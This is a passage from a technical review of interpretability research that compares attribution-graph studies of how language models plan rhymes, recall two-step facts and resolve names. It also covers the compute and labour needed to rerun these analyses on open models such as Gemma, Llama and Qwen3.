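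A test that keeps attention frozen would not show this either. Suppressing a feature for "John has already occurred" would leave the attention weights at 0.6 and 0.1, so the feature would appear to have little effect. Birardi and Paulo let the model recompute its attention during their interventions, so their test is more informative on this point.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap in a simpler task. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attends to that word. An induction head would attend to it because the word before it was "Aunt". When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the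 model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

The older methods still have an advantage for IOI, because path patching and ACDC's finer graph can both separate a head's queries from its keys and values.

### Tracing attention as well

Features can in principle explain attention too. Before normalisation across positions, the attention score between two tokens depends on the residual stream at both of them:

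score = xᵀ W_QK y

where x is the residual stream at the token doing the attending, y is the residual stream at the attended token, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If x is a sum of features with activations aᵢ and decoder vectors dᵢ, and y is a sum of features with activations bⱼ and decoder vectors fⱼ, then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ)

plus terms for the token embeddings, biases and errors. Each term belongs to a pair of features. On IOI, one such pair might be "John has already occurred" at the final "to" and "John" at the first mention of the name. If its term is negative, the pair lowers the name mover's attention to "John", which is what the S-inhibition heads should do according to the hand-found account.

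Ameisen and colleagues describe this approach as a direction for future work and note two difficulties. The number of feature pairs grows quickly, with 100 active features at each of two tokens making 10,000 pairs for every head. Several heads may also share one behaviour, so looking at each head separately could be misleading. They suggest learning sparse features for attention layers, or replacing those layers as they replaced the MLP blocks. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and combined the features with the query and key matrices.

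The open-source tool CLT-Forge still freezes attention. It computes its graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a public implementation of Anthropic's method. Draye and colleagues call attention attribution an important next step, citing 2025 work by Kamath and colleagues, and plan to add their own method from the same year. On IOI, Franco and colleagues' ACC++ traces why heads attend where they do, which these graphs do not show.

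Draye and colleagues list Greater-Than and a multilingual analysis as the published uses of cross-layer transcoders, but not IOI. The closest evidence for IOI comes from Li and Subramani's experiment with sparse autoencoder features, where the features that pick out the name seemed to change from prompt to prompt. Attribution graphs for IOI would probably have the same problem.

An earlier attempt to explain GPT-2 Small's predictions entirely with sparse autoencoder circuits failed, though it didn't focus on IOI. *Not explaining GPT 2 small forward passes* concludes that separate approximations of each layer can't be combined into a full explanation, and that features spanning several layers are probably necessary. Cross-layer transcoders provide such features but can also skip the model's intermediate steps.

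## Attribution-graph findings rerun on other models

Many of the best-known findings from attribution graphs come from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither the model's weights nor its 30-million-feature transcoder is public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the same model. They have instead looked for the same mechanisms in open models, most often the mechanism for writing rhymes.

### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

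A model writing a rhyming couplet could choose the last word in advance or only when it gets there. Anthropic gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. These features received input from features for the sound at the end of the first line.

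The researchers then suppressed both features and amplified a feature for "green" from another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it affected the last word only when done at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between, by promoting comparisons such as "like a". In a sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the amplified word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

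### Two conditions for planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans without writing the plan down. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to output that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

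For example, a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas". The model meets the forward condition if removing that representation stops it from saying "Austin" later. It meets the backward condition only if the representation also causes it to say "is" before "Austin", which is unlikely because it would say "is" whatever the capital was.

Testing both conditions requires an intervention. Earlier studies often relied on probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activity. Hanna and Ameisen show why probes aren't enough. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and in Llama 3 8B a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activity at the last token of the prompt. They then replaced the activity at that token, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different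 animal. No model they tested switched to the other animal in more than 10% of cases.

### Short-range planning in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer. They started with tasks in which a small word depends on the word after it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the next word is "accountant". The table gives the results for the less common form in each task, where a model can't succeed by always choosing the more common one.

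| Task | Less common form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "an" | 14B right over 80% of the time; 0.6B and 1.7B always choose "a" |
| "is" or "are" | "is" | 8B and 14B always right; 4B just below chance |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | "la" | no model above 60% |

The smaller models often represented a word before they wrote it. On the second task, they computed that one dog was left but didn't use that answer in time to choose the right verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

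In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Turning the planning features off made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying their activation by five made "an" more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the "accountant" features promote "an" largely through other features. This meets both conditions for planning, but only two tokens ahead. In the Spanish task, the researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

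### Qwen3 looks up the rhyme late

For the longer task, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had each model write the second line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting matching vowels as rhymes.

Its graphs show a different process from Haiku's. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. As it nears the end, features for "near the end of a line" become active and make it attend to the end of the first line. There it picks up features for the rhyming sound, which promote a suitable word. Attribution graphs treat attention as fixed, so the researchers had to test the attention step separately. Redirecting the attention of the five heads that seemed most responsible lowered rhyming accuracy, but by less than suppressing the "near the end" features did.

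They also suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and amplified features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition. That condition is fairly easy to meet here, because a model that looks up the rhyme only at the last moment would also change its answer after this intervention.

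The backward condition is more demanding, and the models did not clearly meet it. The researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the second line written under steering, then had the steered model finish both. If the model had been writing towards the new rhyme under steering, it should have used that rhyme more often when finishing the steered line than when finishing the original. It used the new rhyme about equally often for both. This test could miss a small effect because steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme whichever line it is finishing.

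The 14B model showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In a minority of couplets, it had a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features partway through children's stories, the model sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of its outputs contained the word, led up to it properly and made sense.

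### The line break in other open models

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the two smallest Qwen3 models, in seven combinations of model, public cross-layer transcoder and rhyme. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last rhyme. Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any combination. In six combinations, steering worked only at the last token of the prompt, and in the seventh only one token earlier. It raised the injected word's probability from almost zero to at most 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, but never above 0.01 in the Qwen3 models.

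A feature that promotes a word can act on the output most directly at the last token, so an effect there is not evidence of a plan. Random features usually had their largest effect there too, though that effect was far smaller. The features Jacopin steered were also inactive at that token before he intervened, so he can't have been suppressing a plan that they represented.

Prompts that stop just before the rhyme leave a model almost nothing to plan, so Jacopin also had the models write the whole last line. Steering Gemma at the line break put the injected word at the start of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but it did not redirect the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

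Jacopin chose features by the words they promote instead of tracing them from a graph, so he could have missed features that represent a plan more abstractly. He therefore ran a test on Gemma that needs no transcoder. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and copied the activity at the following line break from one poem into the other, in every layer. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

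This test leaves the original last word of the third line in place, so a model that looks back at that word would still find the old rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found this kind of late lookup in Qwen3, and it would also explain Jacopin's result in Gemma. His steering experiment would still be worth repeating with features traced from an attribution graph. This should be possible, since Birardi and Paulo obtained such graphs for Gemma 2 2B with a public cross-layer transcoder.

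The size of the steering effect depends heavily on choices that have little to do with the model. For the same rhyme in Qwen3-0.6B, Jacopin raised the injected word's probability to 0.009 with one transcoder but only to 0.0000015 with another. He attributes such differences to the transcoders, but his tests suggest that the choice of feature matters as much. When he injected another of the first transcoder's features, the probability rose by a factor of 3.5 instead of 33,860. The best steering strength also varied by a factor of 25 between combinations, and Anthropic had not published the strength it used on Haiku.

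Gemma 2 9B is a closer match to Haiku. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature in this model that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a couplet with that rhyme, the feature is active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. Steering at the first line break changes the rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B has a feature for the same rhyme, but it isn't active at the line break, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme. The two models are about the same size, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break. In Haiku, the rest of the line also adapted to the new word, but the change of rhyme in Gemma doesn't show that this happens there too.

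Larger models seem to store more about the rhyme at the line break. The probes in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) predict the rhyme better from the line break than from the first token of the new line. In Gemma 3, this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. This is consistent with planning that improves with scale, but the model may not use the information a probe can detect. In Jacopin's experiment, the activity at Gemma's line break differed according to the last word of the third line, but copying that activity had no clear effect on the rhyme.

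### Two-step facts

The finding on two-step factual recall has replicated more clearly in other models. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its attribution graph has one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

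In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organisations published a joint report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model. Features for Texas became active first, followed by features that promote "Austin". This model also had shortcuts.

Birardi and Paulo extended their feature swaps in Gemma 2 2B from the Dallas example to all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, and the model's answer changed to the intended capital in 72.8% of them. Some states, including Nevada and Maine, hardly ever worked as targets, probably because the model rarely names their capitals in the first place.

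This success rate does not cleanly test the middle step because, as with Dallas, any combination of city, state and capital features could count as a success. Amplifying the features for "Austin" could change the answer without going through Texas. The best evidence for the middle step would be the success rate when only the state features change, as in the California experiment on Haiku.

### Multilingual features and addition

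There is less evidence on multilingual features. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it uses many of the same features for the meaning and separate ones for the output language. Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. Lindsey and colleagues include a graph of the French prompt for Gemma 2 2B, but don't analyse it. In Haiku, the features for "opposite" seem to act partly by changing where attention heads attend, which an attribution graph can't show. A matching graph in Gemma could therefore confirm only part of the mechanism.

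On the Spanish task, the planning features that Hanna and Ameisen did find in Qwen3 often responded to the English word for the Spanish noun, which hints that the model shares some features between the two languages. But changing those features had little effect, so they may not matter much to the model's choice of article.

Two graphs can also agree because the same method produced them. In Haiku, the graphs for addition contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with evidence from Kantamneni and others that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Training a transcoder preserves information but not its geometry, so the features can break up a structure such as a helix. Lookup features in a second model's graph would therefore be only weak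 evidence that the two models add in the same way.

### What a rerun costs

Each new model needs a new transcoder, new feature labels and a new grouping of features. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. It has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in all. They trained it on 300 million tokens of text, and the model's recorded activations on that text would have taken up about 20 terabytes if they had not been compressed to about 4.

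Cross-layer transcoders grow quickly with model depth because their features write to every later layer as well as their own. A 16-layer model needs 136 sets of output weights and a 32-layer model needs 528, nearly four times as many for twice the depth. Per-layer transcoders need only one set per layer, which is one reason to use them even though their graphs have longer paths.

Researchers can reuse transcoders that others have trained. Anthropic used transcoders from an earlier project, GemmaScope, for the Gemma graphs in its open-source tools. Hanna and Ameisen also used existing transcoders, and they estimate that their experiments would take about one day on a single H200 GPU. But their set only covered models up to 14B, so they could test only the answers of Qwen3-32B. They also attribute the absence of comparisons between model families to a lack of transcoders for similarly capable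 models.

A new transcoder's features have no names. Draye and colleagues' software runs a large amount of text through the model, collects the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and can then have a language model describe the feature based on those passages. Every transcoder needs its own run of this process, even a second one for the same model.

Interpreting the graphs can take even longer than training. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. At that rate, reading the graphs for the 100 couplets that Hanna and Ameisen traced in each of five models would take 1,000 hours.

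Hanna and Ameisen read only some of their graphs and wrote rules to find the relevant features in the rest. For example, a feature counted as planning for "accountant" if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted that word or had at least five texts containing the word among the ten that activated it most. Their rule for rhyme features was less reliable and missed a fair number of them, which may have weakened the steering results.

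### How much of the grouping a program can do

Birardi and Paulo automate the grouping of features with a method they call probe prompting. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five related prompts about them. The method records where each feature is most active in these prompts, then uses fixed rules to assign it one of four roles. A feature may respond to one word, to a family of related words, or to a relationship spread across the sentence, or it may promote a word the model being analyzed is about to output. Features with the same role and name form a group.

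The extra prompts help because a single prompt can be misleading. In the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active on "is", which suggested that it detected that verb. In the related prompts, it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital". The program therefore labelled it as a feature for saying "capital".

For the Dallas graph, the program's groups changed the model's answer about as reliably as groups made by hand. On other two-step questions, the same rules changed the answer as intended in 77.8% of pairs for questions about the author of a book with a given character, 41.7% for questions about the founder of a company that makes a given product, and 18.9% for questions about painters. Random features succeeded at most 7.6% of the time on these questions.

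The program can do most of the sorting for simple factual questions, but a person still has to choose the prompts and decide which concepts belong to the input, the middle step and the answer. The rules came from work on state capitals in Gemma 2 2B, and Birardi and Paulo did not test them on another model. They may also work less well for other kinds of mechanism. The rhyming circuit in Qwen3 depends on features for "near the end of a line", and a program that names features after words in the prompt would probably label them poorly.

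### Matching features between models

Graphs from two models can't be compared node by node, because each transcoder learns and numbers its features separately, so feature 5862 in one is unrelated to feature 5862 in another. Attention head numbers don't correspond across separately trained models either, but heads are part of the model itself. The number of transcoder features and how they divide up a concept depend on how the transcoder was trained.

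In Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen found separate transcoder features for the vowel and the final consonant of a rhyme. Another model's transcoder might have a single feature for words ending in "-ayed". Comparing the nodes of the two models' graphs would then show no match, even if both models chose the rhyme in the same way.

Researchers can match features across models by what they respond to, then compare how each model uses them. The "night" features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B respond to the same words, so their different behaviour at the line break is informative. Matching a whole graph this way takes a lot of work and depends on the labels being right.

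The alternative is to train one set of features on both models. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues did this for pairs of large vision models in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (ICML 2026), by extending cross-layer transcoders across models as well as layers. They found a circuit in each model for recognising a given class of image, such as rabbits, and checked which features the two circuits shared.

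The overlap was typically a few hundred features per pair of models. These shared features alone kept 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available to both models but belonged to only one model's circuit. Two models can therefore represent the same concept but differ in whether they use it for a task, which a comparison of features alone would miss.

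Joint training may make models look more similar than they are. It rewards sparse features, so it may favour one shared feature over two similar ones, just as cross-layer transcoders can merge separate steps of a computation. Thasarathan and colleagues have stronger evidence from an experiment that transferred the ability to recognise a class from one model to another without further training the second model, but they did not test language models. Joint training must also be repeated for each pair of models, so comparing ten models with one another would take 45 training runs, compared with ten for separate transcoders.
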